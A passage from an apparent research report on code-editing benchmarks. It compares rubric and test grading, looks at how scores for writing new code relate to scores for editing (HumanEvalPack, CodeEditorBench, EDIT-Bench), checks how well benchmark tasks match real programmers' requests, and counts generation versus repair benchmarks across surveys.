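Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison that accompanies Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and 3.6 points above Claude Opus 5.5's score in October. The benchmark has somewhat more than a hundred tasks, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

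Other organisations can now run the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes its own implementation of it, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. This implementation is a check on how Cognition runs the models, but it still uses Cognition's criteria.

### Rubrics compared with tests

Anyone who has a test can rerun it on the same code and normally get the same result. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, and it is hard to test whether code is readable or duplicates an existing function. A rubric can cover both, but somebody has to choose the criteria, weigh them and decide which ones are blockers. Lu and colleagues therefore use tests wherever they can, and have a language model judge only the qualities that are hard to test.

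Maintainers don't always agree on those choices. In METR's study, they rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted. A FrontierCode rubric applies the same standard to every model, but another maintainer of the same project might choose a different one. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, some maintainers would surely have merged Claude Opus 4.8's version and mentioned the problem in a comment.

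The language model that applies the rubric can also be wrong. The research organisation RAND notes that such judges can be biased, easily thrown off and disagree with experts, although its own experiments include essay grading, which is quite different from code review. pakodas lists two known biases: judges tend to prefer longer answers and to favour models from their own family. A preference for length would be especially harmful for edits, because unnecessary code is one of the faults the rubric should catch. Narrow yes-or-no criteria probably reduce this risk, because they leave the judge less room to rely on a general impression.

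Rubric scores seem to reflect whether code works. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, scored patches with rubrics and compared the scores with the results of hidden tests. Patches that passed the tests mostly had rubric scores near the maximum, while the scores of failing patches were lower or more spread out. But agreement with tests can't show whether a rubric accurately measures the qualities that tests miss. A better check would be to give maintainers patches with high and low rubric scores, without telling them the scores, and see which ones they would merge.

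## Does skill at writing new code predict skill at editing?

The evidence suggests that models much better at writing new code are usually better at editing code too, but models of similar strength often rank differently on the two tasks. A generation benchmark is therefore only a partial substitute for an editing benchmark.

### The same problems as writing, fixing and explaining

When a model scores higher on HumanEval than on an editing benchmark, the reason may be that HumanEval's problems are easier. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, got around this by turning HumanEval's 164 problems into three tasks, which together make up HumanEvalPack:

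- **Writing.** This is the original HumanEval task.
- **Fixing.** The model gets a faulty version of the function and the tests, and repairs it. One of the researchers added every bug by hand, so that the code still runs but fails at least one test. In one problem, the function should return the decimal part of a number, and the bug is a superfluous `+ 1.0`.
- **Explaining.** The model describes a correct function in words, then has to rebuild the function from its own description. The tests run on the rebuilt version.

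The table gives the percentage of Python problems that each model solved in one attempt. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are useful only for comparing the tasks.

| Model | Writing | Fixing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 47.0 | 64.6 |
| WizardCoder | 57.3 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
| OctoCoder | 46.2 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| OctoGeeX | 44.7 | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| InstructCodeT5+ | 37.0 | 2.7 | 20.8 |
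| CodeGeeX2 | 35.9 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| StarCoder | 33.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| StarChat-β | 33.5 | 18.1 | 25.4 |
| BLOOMZ | 15.6 | 16.6 | 14.7 |

The four models that rank highest at writing code also rank highest at fixing it, in the same order. The other five rank differently on the two tasks. InstructCodeT5+ drops from fifth at writing to last at fixing, while BLOOMZ, which ranks last at writing, fixes more bugs than three of the other models. The rank correlation between writing and fixing is 0.70, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones, but nine models are too few to estimate it precisely.

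Some of the differences have little to do with understanding code. StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 scored zero at explaining because they answered with code instead of words. In the fixing task, models often returned the faulty function unchanged. They had most trouble with bugs that require deleting something, like the extra `+ 1.0`. WizardCoder fixed 11 per cent of these bugs, but 45 per cent of those with a wrong value.

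Most of GPT-4's fall from 86.6 per cent on writing code to 47.0 per cent on fixing it comes from missing information. The fixing prompt leaves out the docstring, so the model has to work out from the tests what the function should do. When Muennighoff and colleagues supplied the docstring instead of the tests, GPT-4 fixed 88.4 per cent. They point out that a model can then ignore the faulty code and write the function from its description. But OctoCoder solved 53.8 per cent when given both the docstring and the faulty code, compared with 46.2 per cent from the docstring alone, so the faulty code seems to have helped it.

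A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence that editing involves something extra. The team trained StarCoder further on different collections of examples and tested each version in Python:

| Extra training | Writing | Fixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 8.7 |
| Chat dialogues | 46.4 | 23.1 |
| Chat dialogues and data from code benchmarks | 45.0 | 28.4 |
| Chat dialogues and edits from GitHub | 46.2 | 30.4 |

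Training on the chat dialogues improved both writing new code and fixing bugs. Adding the GitHub edits, about a fifth of which were bug fixes, raised bug-fixing scores by another seven points but left scores for writing new code unchanged, so the edits would have seemed useless on HumanEval alone. Adding the benchmark data instead of the edits produced most of the same gain in bug fixing.

OctoCoder is the model trained on the edits. Averaged over the six programming languages in HumanEvalPack, it fixed slightly more bugs than WizardCoder (27.0 against 25.7 per cent) but was clearly worse at writing new code (35.5 against 40.1 per cent).

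### Editing tasks that rank models differently

CodeEditorBench's later abstract reports a "relative consistency" between models' editing and generation abilities but adds that "notable differences persist", giving no figures for either statement. The paper's results do show how closely model rankings agree across four kinds of editing. The next table gives the positions of five of the 19 models tested, on the filtered set of tasks.

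| Model | Debugging | Translation | Requirement switching | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter 33B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| OctoCoder | 19 | 4 | 15 | 9 |

Across all 19 models, the rank correlations among debugging, translation and requirement switching are between 0.62 and 0.76, about the same as the correlation between writing and fixing code in HumanEvalPack. Polishing, which means making a correct program faster or leaner, has correlations of only −0.13 to 0.11 with the other three tasks, so a model's scores on those tasks barely predict its polishing score.

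The polishing scores are noisy, but noise can't be the whole explanation. When Guo and colleagues repeated the tests with three worked examples in the prompt, the same five models had the highest polishing scores. All five scored above 5 per cent, and no other model reached 2 per cent. These five may be more likely to rewrite code that already works, since a model that returns the program unchanged scores about zero.

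The worked examples also changed other rankings. Gemini Ultra rose from 13th to 8th in requirement switching, so part of its weakness there was in understanding the task.

OctoCoder's last place in debugging is odd for a model trained on bug fixes. It repaired nearly as many Python bugs as WizardCoder in HumanEvalPack, but in CodeEditorBench it repaired 4.2 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for the 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder. Guo and colleagues report that OctoCoder's badly formatted answers often fail to compile. Two benchmarks of debugging can therefore give different results for the same models for reasons unrelated to debugging skill.

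### How EDIT-Bench compares with other leaderboards

Chi and colleagues compared their EDIT-Bench scores with results from Aider polyglot, SWE-bench and the coding part of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They report Pearson correlations (r), which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and p-values, which are the chance of finding a correlation at least as strong if the scores were unrelated. The last two columns of the table follow from r and the number of models.

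| Compared with | Shared models | r | Printed p | p implied by r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −0.27 to 0.65 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena (coding) | 30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.56 | −0.26 to 0.45 |

The printed p-values for Aider polyglot and Chatbot Arena can't be right if the other figures are. With so few models, each p-value would require a correlation of about 0.46.

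If the coefficients are correct, none of the three is clearly different from zero. But the intervals for Aider polyglot and SWE-bench also include values above 0.6, which would be fairly strong correlations. Chi and colleagues take the weak correlation with Aider polyglot as a sign that their benchmark "captures a unique set of difficult edit tasks", but seventeen models are too few to establish that.

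Random error also lowers correlations. EDIT-Bench has just over a hundred original problems, so a score near 55 per cent has a standard error of almost five points. If two benchmarks measure the same ability but half of the variation in each set of scores is due to chance, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5.

These comparisons are also weak evidence about skill at writing new code, because none of the three leaderboards is a pure generation benchmark. SWE-bench and Aider polyglot both give the model code to work on. Chatbot Arena is the closest to a generation benchmark, since most of its coding questions contain no code, but it scores models by votes instead of tests. Chi and colleagues mention this difference as a possible reason for the low correlation. They also suggest that Aider polyglot differs because its exercises don't come from people who needed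 an edit.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first on EDIT-Bench in adding features, changing features and fixing bugs. The only category it did not lead was optimisation, which makes up 8 per cent of the benchmark, or about nine original problems.

### The case for one general ability

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability explains this. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

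Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the general factor in that analysis accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation for 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

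HumanEval is part of the battery used by Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The other four benchmarks test general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics and competition mathematics. For 19 models, one component explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Part of this is trivial, because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, which left an average correlation of 0.71. If k benchmarks all correlate equally, the share that one component explains is

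share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For five benchmarks and r = 0.71, this gives 3.84/5, or 77 per cent, which matches Krakauer's result. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20 per cent.

With the trend removed, HumanEval scores had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. This is the best argument for a general ability that includes editing. If skill at writing Python functions is so closely related to skill at solving word problems, it would be surprising if it were only weakly related to skill at repairing Python functions.

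The argument is still indirect. None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests editing, and only about a fifth of the 39 models in the wider data have a score on SWE-bench Verified. A direct test would need many models with scores on both kinds of benchmark. Some of this data exists. For example, *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) tests the same models on HumanEval+ and several editing benchmarks, including CanItEdit and the fixing task from HumanEvalPack.

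The general factor may also be weaker among recent models. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a trend.

The number of factors also depends on the models, tests and statistical rules. *One Capability or Many?* mentions a study that found eight factors in 60 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but finds that tests with similar content have something in common beyond it. A general factor doesn't show whether models do well on many tests because of one underlying skill or because they learned from much the same text.

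The choice of models helps explain why EDIT-Bench's correlations are weak despite a strong general factor. Correlations are almost automatically high when a sample ranges from very weak to very strong models. On HumanEvalPack, for example, the Pearson correlation between writing and fixing code is 0.81 across all nine models but 0.59 without GPT-4, which was far ahead of the rest. A general factor is least helpful for choosing between two leading models, because their abilities are close together.

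Models' scores on two kinds of code-generation task can correlate as weakly as their scores on generation and editing. *DevBench* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, compares nine models in six programming languages. Scores on its tasks on using software libraries have a rank correlation of only 0.16 with scores on its tasks on understanding what code is for. The latter have a correlation of 0.74 with scores on tasks on continuing a pattern in existing code.

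Editing benchmarks can also measure problems that don't arise in generation, such as unnecessary changes to existing code. Zhu and colleagues measure both the size of a repair and whether it makes the program's structure more complicated.

Even a good SWE-bench score may not predict how well a model edits code alongside a person. *SWE-Touch* uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but a simulated user makes small changes that conflict with the repair while the agent is working. The average success rate of nine frontier models fell by 7.7 points, and their ranking changed.

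## How closely do the tasks match the edits programmers make?

The problems in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench are mostly new features and bug fixes in Python. Programmers also edit code in many other languages, work on websites, update documentation and keep old projects running, and these two benchmarks test little or none of that.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured the mismatch as part of their audit. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the problems by kind of edit and field of work, and compared the results with three records of real programming. They consider these records the best available, but none of them consists of editing requests:

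- Copilot Arena is a code-editor extension that collected over 4.5 million completions. A completion continues the code at the cursor without any instruction, so people may use it for different work.
- AIDev is a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, with pull requests by people for comparison. One pull request may combine many edits, and it doesn't show what anyone asked a model to do.
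- Octoverse is GitHub's annual report. It ranks programming languages by how many people contribute code in them, whether or not those people use AI.

Small differences from these records therefore mean little, but some of the differences are very large.

### Programming languages

All 105 problems in CanItEdit are in Python. In EDIT-Bench, about 90 per cent of the original problems are in Python and the rest are in JavaScript. Neither benchmark has problems in Java, C#, Go, Rust or TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type labels that has been GitHub's most-used language since August 2025. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur put Python's share of real AI-assisted programming at 20 to 30 per cent.

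Python's share may be higher among editing requests. Chi and colleagues report that 43 per cent of the code they recorded for EDIT-Bench was in Python, 21 per cent in JavaScript or TypeScript, 18 per cent in PHP and 7 per cent in HTML. Their 458 users may not be typical, but their requests for edits were real. Python is also heavily over-represented in the benchmarks by this measure.

JavaScript lost most of its share of the problems when Chi and colleagues wrote the tests. They started with 999 Python and 234 JavaScript files, of which 370 and 100 seemed interesting enough to keep. They then produced working tests for 104 of the remaining Python problems (28 per cent) and nine of the JavaScript ones (9 per cent). They mention that JavaScript programs are especially complicated to set up for testing.

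Benchmarks built from whole projects cover more languages. SWE-bench Pro includes TypeScript, and the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SWE-Bench++, which has 11,133 tasks in eleven languages. The lack of TypeScript is therefore a gap only in small-edit benchmarks.

### Kinds of edit

New features and fixes make up 79 per cent of EDIT-Bench and 86 per cent of CanItEdit. Neither benchmark has any problems about documentation, general upkeep, changes to how a program is built, or changes to the automatic checks that run on new code. These four categories account for 31.4 per cent of people's pull requests and 19.8 per cent of agents' in AIDev. The audit's abstract also lists testing as missing, but each benchmark has two problems about tests.

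The exact shares depend on who classifies the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 36 per cent of EDIT-Bench as fixes, while Chi and colleagues counted 22 per cent. The four empty categories are harder to explain by differences in classification, but a category's share of pull requests may not equal its share of editing requests. For example, someone who needs a newer version of a library may change the version number by hand rather than ask a model to do it.

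There is some direct evidence that programmers ask models for documentation. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, studied Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal code editor that changes highlighted code on request. They collected 159 requests with unsatisfactory results and set aside the 54 (about a third) that asked only for documentation or a simple renaming, because it was hard to say objectively what was wrong with the answers. The sample contains only failures, so their share of all requests could be quite different.

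Chi and colleagues also removed stylistic requests, such as adding a comment, from EDIT-Bench. So documentation is missing partly because researchers left it out, and one reason to do so is that it is hard to write a test for the quality of a comment.

The survey's list suggests that larger benchmarks have much the same gap. Most of its entries cover only bugs and features. One exception is SWE-CI, a set of 100 Python tasks that also includes maintenance.

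### Fields of work

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used Copilot Arena's categories to compare the programs' purposes. The table gives percentages, some of which can be calculated from the audit's other figures.

| Field | Copilot Arena | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other backend work | 26 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Web pages and other frontend work | 20 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Algorithms | 18 | 68.6 | at most 19.4 |
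| Data processing | 15 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| AI and machine learning | 7 | 12.4 | 36.1 |
| Games and simulations | 3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

CanItEdit mainly tests edits to algorithmic code. It has no backend or frontend problems, although these fields make up 46 per cent of the activity in Copilot Arena. EDIT-Bench covers a better mix of fields, but its share of AI programs is five times Copilot Arena's. Its problems come from users of a free extension for trying out AI models, who may be unusually interested in AI, and the selection of testable problems may have shifted the balance further.

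### Several problems about one program

While reading EDIT-Bench's unsolved problems, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur noticed that some used the same code. They then used a model that turns code into lists of numbers to search both benchmarks for similar programs, and checked every match by hand.

In EDIT-Bench, 31 of the 108 problems (29 per cent) use the same code as at least one other problem, which leaves 86 different programs. One program that simulates stock trading appears three times, with a different request each time. A program that loads a collection of captioned photos appears eleven times, more than any other, so a model that handles it badly could lose ten percentage points.

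CanItEdit has only three such pairs. (The audit counts 103 different programs, but three pairs among 105 problems leave 102.)

Two requests about the same program, such as adding a record of trading fees and adding a log, can test different things. But their results are probably related, because a model that misunderstands the program may fail both. EDIT-Bench's scores are therefore less certain than they would be with 108 independent problems.

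### How programmers phrase their requests

Chi and colleagues print requests from their users next to instructions that annotators wrote for other benchmarks. These three pairs compare EDIT-Bench with CanItEdit:

| Kind of edit | Typed by a programmer at work | Written for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | "add example usage" | "Add a method called 'header'", then what the method should return |
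| Repair | An error message that begins "RuntimeError: Cannot close a running event loop" | "Fix combination_unlimited_rep() so that it returns the right result", then what the right result is |
| Optimisation | "optimize the computation by better batching the latter part" | A request to speed up a search algorithm called bm25 "by avoiding frequency calculations" |

In the first two pairs, the annotator specifies what the finished code should do, while the programmer leaves the model to work that out. The two instructions in the third pair are much more alike, though "the latter part" makes sense only to someone looking at the code.

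The typed requests average 238 characters, compared with 140 in CanItEdit and 100 in EditEval. Their lengths vary greatly, probably because some users type a few words and others paste in a long error message.

Even EDIT-Bench's requests are probably clearer than the average request in real use, because the annotators dropped problems they still found ambiguous after looking at the code.

### Failed requests at Google

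Nam and colleagues analysed four weeks of records from regular users of Transform Code, whose requests were usually a single sentence of about 15 words or fewer. In one case, a developer highlighted a loop and made a vague request, "simplify this". The developer wanted more compact code with the same behaviour, but the model's shorter version behaved differently.

The researchers examined 72 failed requests, comparing each with the code that the developer eventually ended up with. A request could have up to two faults:

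| What the request left out | Requests |
|---|---|
| A detail such as a name, value or type | 28 |
| How to make the change | 28 |
| The purpose of the change | 12 |
| Facts about the rest of the project | 11 |
| Where to make the change | 6 |
| Nothing obvious | 5 |

When a language model that could see the desired result rewrote the requests, 43 of the 72 succeeded. AutoPrompter, a more realistic tool, had to infer the missing details from the code and the failed edit, and 9 of 33 other requests succeeded after it rewrote them. The code therefore supplies some of what a short request omits, but often not enough.

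Developers put little effort into rewording their requests. About 7 per cent of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous one word for word, and one developer sent the same request up to 13 times. After rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing the change themselves.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite Nam and colleagues' study, under other authors' names, as evidence that models often change code outside the requested region, but the study doesn't report that. Its closest category covers requests that didn't say where to make the change. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested whether models could continue an edit that a developer had begun, and the frontier models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily.

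That experiment also points to a kind of editing that instructed benchmarks leave out, in which the model must infer the next change from the previous ones. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits*, examined 38,000 saved changes from popular GitHub projects and found that 53.6 per cent contained linked edits of a few common types, such as renaming a function and updating the code that uses it. A programmer who has made the first of these edits may want the model to make the rest without being asked.

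### Requests to coding agents

People ask coding agents for many things besides edits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts from open-source developers who had agreed to share their sessions. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2 per cent. Version control accounted for 12.6 per cent, and writing new code and debugging for 12.1 per cent each. Almost a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories. These developers were early adopters, and about 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code, so other users may have different habits.

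*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from this collection with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7 per cent of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. Nearly all the benchmark descriptions were formal in tone, while 87 per cent of the real requests were casual.

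To see how much this matters, they produced shorter, more casual versions of 381 benchmark tasks and kept the original tests. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 per cent. On bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised scores by about eight points, whereas including steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects.

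Some of the loss may come from tests that require details missing from the request, as with CanItEdit's terse instructions. The experiment also gives the model only one request, while real users can add information later. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns. A single-request benchmark can't measure how well a model responds to such corrections.

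### The origin of the 19 per cent figure

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur write that instructed editing accounts for roughly 19 per cent of conversations with coding assistants. They take the figure from Cassano and colleagues, who searched one million conversations with 25 chatbots for specially formatted blocks of code. Of the 4,188 conversations with such blocks, 831 included a request to edit code, which is 19.8 per cent, though the paper gives it as 19.

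The figure therefore describes only conversations with formatted code, on general chatbots, in 2023 or earlier. Cassano and colleagues point out that their search must have missed others. Editing is probably more common with an assistant in a code editor, because the assistant already has the code, whereas a chatbot user has to paste it in.

SWE-chat is newer and much closer to programmers' daily work, but it doesn't provide a figure to replace the 19 per cent. Its categories don't separate edits from other tasks, and a request for "new code" in an existing project usually requires an edit too. The 19 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that people were asking chatbots to edit code by 2023, but weak evidence of how often they ask coding assistants to do so now.

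### The same comparison for code generation

HumanEval and MBPP have some of these gaps as well:

| | CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench | HumanEval and MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | About 95 per cent Python | Python only, with later versions in other languages |
| Tasks | Mostly features and fixes | New standalone functions |
| Web programming | None in CanItEdit, some in EDIT-Bench | Almost none |
| Source of the requests | Annotators in CanItEdit, programmers at work in EDIT-Bench | Researchers and annotators |
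| Problems that share starting code | 17 per cent | None, as there is no starting program |

Both kinds of benchmark focus on Python and on short, self-contained exercises. Generation benchmarks have been easier to extend to other languages. Cassano and colleagues mention MultiPL-E, which extends HumanEval and MBPP to at least 18 more programming languages. A standalone function needs little besides its description and tests, so moving it to another language is fairly simple. An editing problem also needs a natural starting program in the new language, and often the libraries that the program uses.

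HumanEval's descriptions are also tidier than what people type into a chatbot. This matters more for editing, where a model can often use the code to fill in details that the request leaves out. A benchmark with carefully written instructions hardly tests that skill.

The lack of maintenance tasks is a more serious gap in editing benchmarks than in generation benchmarks. Updating a library and correcting outdated documentation are ordinary edits to existing code, so a model could score well on CanItEdit or EDIT-Bench and still do them badly. A test of writing new functions has no reason to include such tasks.

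## Are there really fewer editing benchmarks?

Yes, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as editing. The largest surveys find two to four times as many benchmarks for code generation as for program repair. Some papers report only two or three editing benchmarks in total, but those figures come from an incomplete list and a deliberately narrow definition.

### Three editing benchmarks out of 25

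The AdaptEval paper by Zhang and colleagues lists 25 other benchmarks, drawn from a search for generation or editing tests that came with an academic paper published between January 2023 and October 2024. It classifies 15 as generation, seven as mixed and three as editing: SWE-bench, DebugBench and CodeEditorBench. The paper presents these three as the only editing benchmarks.

Other benchmarks that test editing include CanItEdit, EditEval and HumanEvalPack, all from 2023, and RES-Q, a set of 100 handmade editing tasks in whole projects, from June 2024. Adding CanItEdit, EditEval and RES-Q raises the number of editing benchmarks from three to six. HumanEvalPack would join the mixed group, where at least three benchmarks (CoderUJB, CodeApex and xCodeEval) already include some repair.

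But the list also omits generation benchmarks. BigCodeBench, NaturalCodeBench, EvoEval and DomainEval all came out between March and August 2024. Adding only the missing editing benchmarks would therefore make the gap look too small. The list is some evidence that generation had more benchmarks, but we can't tell from it how many more.

### From 180 benchmarks to two

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur reached an even lower number. They started with the 180 benchmarks in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* and added EDIT-Bench, which the survey didn't yet include. One of them then narrowed down the list:

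1. Keep only benchmarks related to generation or editing. This left 101.
2. Remove benchmarks in which the model works as an agent or over several turns, those that ask for new code from scratch, and those that cover only bug fixing. This left CodeEditorBench, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench.
3. Remove benchmarks whose instructions come from a language model. This eliminated CodeEditorBench and left two.

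The final count of editing benchmarks is so small because the rules exclude agents and pure bug fixing. The rule against agents removes SWE-bench as researchers now use it and its many successors. The rule against pure bug fixing removes DebugBench and nearly all earlier work on program repair.

These rules suit the audit's purpose, which was to examine benchmarks for a programmer who highlights some code and asks for a change. The resulting count covers only that situation. Even so, it may be slightly too low, because it omits EditEval, which has human-written instructions and includes more than bug fixes.

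The survey that supplied the 180 benchmarks describes both editing and bug fixing as changing source code to correct errors. Pure repair is therefore the standard case of editing in the survey, but Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's definition excludes it.

### Counts from larger surveys

*Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, covering 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Generation is the most common task, with 235 benchmarks (35 per cent). Code reasoning, which includes predicting a program's output, is second with 85, and program repair is third.

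Repair therefore has at most 85 benchmarks. It has at least 55, because Cao and colleagues counted 22 new ones in 2024 and 33 in 2025. So there are between 2.8 and 4.3 generation benchmarks for every repair benchmark.

*Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker et al., 2025) found a smaller gap. Of the 273 benchmarks it covers, 34.4 per cent (about 94) are for generation and 15.4 per cent (about 42) are for repair and maintenance, a ratio of about 2.2 to one.

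The two surveys report very similar shares for generation but different totals. For 2024, Cao and colleagues counted 210 new benchmarks and Koohestani and colleagues counted 71. One reason is that Koohestani and colleagues checked whether each benchmark was publicly available. But Cao and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of theirs weren't, so most of the difference must have other causes. If systematic searches can differ by a factor of three, a short list in a paper's background section can easily miss several editing benchmarks.

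*Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 178 benchmarks by stage of software development. About 61 per cent belong to implementation, 5 per cent to requirements and 3 per cent to design, and six span several stages. That leaves roughly 49 for testing and maintenance together. These 49 should include most editing benchmarks, but they also include benchmarks in which a model writes tests. The paper lists 59 benchmarks for code generation and completion alone.

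Ten of those 59 consist of HumanEval or MBPP problems, either in their original form, with more tests, or in other programming languages. There are therefore fewer distinct sets of problems than there are generation benchmarks. Editing benchmarks have some of the same duplication, since many recent ones are variations on SWE-bench, but those usually contain new tasks.

On the other hand, Wang and colleagues count text-to-SQL separately, though turning a question into a database query is also writing new code from a description. Including their 12 text-to-SQL benchmarks would raise the generation total to 71.

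*Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 benchmarks released before June 2025. It groups them into broad areas such as coding assistance, testing and maintenance, so the total can't be split directly into generation and editing. It includes only benchmarks that someone had used to evaluate a language model, which leaves out older collections of bugs that researchers used only with other repair tools. There may be many such collections, since another review it mentions found 73 benchmarks for debugging alone.

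The next table shows how much the definition affects the ratio. The second row is a correction to the editing side only.

| What counts as editing | Source | Generation | Editing | Generation benchmarks per editing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions, a single turn, more than bug fixes | Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur | at most 99 | 2 | at most 50 |
| Editing is the main purpose | Zhang and colleagues | 15 | 3 | 5 |
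| The same, with CanItEdit, EditEval and RES-Q added | Zhang and colleagues, corrected | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Program repair | Cao and colleagues | 235 | 55 to 85 | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Repair and maintenance | Koohestani and colleagues | about 94 | about 42 | 2.2 |
| Everything in testing and maintenance | Wang and colleagues | 59 | at most about 49 | at least 1.2 |

The figure of 50 is an upper limit, because the other 99 benchmarks include repair and agentic editing as well as generation. The two middle rows, which come from large surveys and use repair as the measure of editing, are the most informative. They probably overstate the gap somewhat, because repair is only one kind of editing.

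### The same benchmark under different headings

Surveys often disagree about what a particular benchmark tests, and some of their choices affect the balance between generation and editing:

- **xCodeEval** is mixed according to Zhang and colleagues and a reasoning benchmark according to Cao and colleagues. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists it under editing and bug fixing.
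- **HumanEvalPack** is under code summarisation in Cao and colleagues' survey, which fits only its explaining task.
- **StudentEval** has 1,749 items. Wang and colleagues describe them as programming prompts and count the benchmark as generation, while Koohestani and colleagues describe them as buggy programs and list it with repair.
- **FEA-Bench** asks a model to add features to existing projects. Wang and colleagues list it under generation, although adding a feature to existing code is an edit.
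- **Aider polyglot** appears in Koohestani and colleagues' table of benchmarks that turn ordinary language into code, even though companies quote it as evidence of editing skill.

Cao and colleagues also don't make clear which task they counted SWE-bench under. They mention it as an example of program repair, but don't include it in their list of the five most-cited repair benchmarks. Since it is widely cited, they probably counted it under another task. If they did the same with its successors, their count of repair benchmarks leaves out a large part of editing.

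Labeling each benchmark as either generation or editing works badly for this comparison, because a benchmark like HumanEvalPack includes both kinds of task. Counting tasks would be more accurate, but someone would have to decide whether, for example, CodeEditorBench's three levels of debugging difficulty are one task or three.

### Repair benchmarks came first

The gap is also fairly new. Koohestani and colleagues found that repair and maintenance had the largest share of benchmarks in the early years of their survey, which begins in 2014. Generation became prominent only around 2020, as large language models improved.

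Cao and colleagues' list shows the same pattern. It has eight entries for the years 2014 to 2017, and four of them are collections of bugs:

| Year | Collection | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Defects4J | Real bugs from Java projects |
| 2015 | ManyBugs and IntroClass | 185 and 998 bugs, for research on repairing C programs |
| 2017 | QuixBugs | 40 small programs with one bug each |
| 2017 | DeepFix | Common errors in C programs |

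The other four entries are mainly about recognising, describing or comparing code. HumanEval and MBPP followed only in 2021.

Defects4J is the best known of these collections. René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst created it for research on software testing, and researchers on automatic repair soon adopted it. Each bug comes with the programmers' fix and with tests that expose it. A repair tool receives the faulty program and must produce a patch that makes the tests pass. SWE-bench tasks have much the same structure, except that the model also receives a user's issue.

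Papers on language models can overlook the older collections because those test program repair rather than instructed code editing. A Defects4J task, for example, includes no request from a person. Early repair tools mostly searched for patches automatically and couldn't have used one.

Researchers now also use Defects4J to evaluate language models. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) measures repair with the 835 bugs in Defects4J 2.0 and the 164 single-function bugs in HumanEval-Java. For generation, it uses 1,180 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes how to build benchmarks automatically from a written specification, but still uses Defects4J as a standard of comparison for its repair tasks. None of the 31 projects in its new repair benchmark appears in Defects4J.

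However, age is a disadvantage in a test of language models. Many of the bugs in Defects4J and their fixes have been public for over a decade, so current models have likely seen them in training. An old repair benchmark still counts as an editing benchmark, but its scores may be a poor measure of a current model's ability.

### Is editing catching up?

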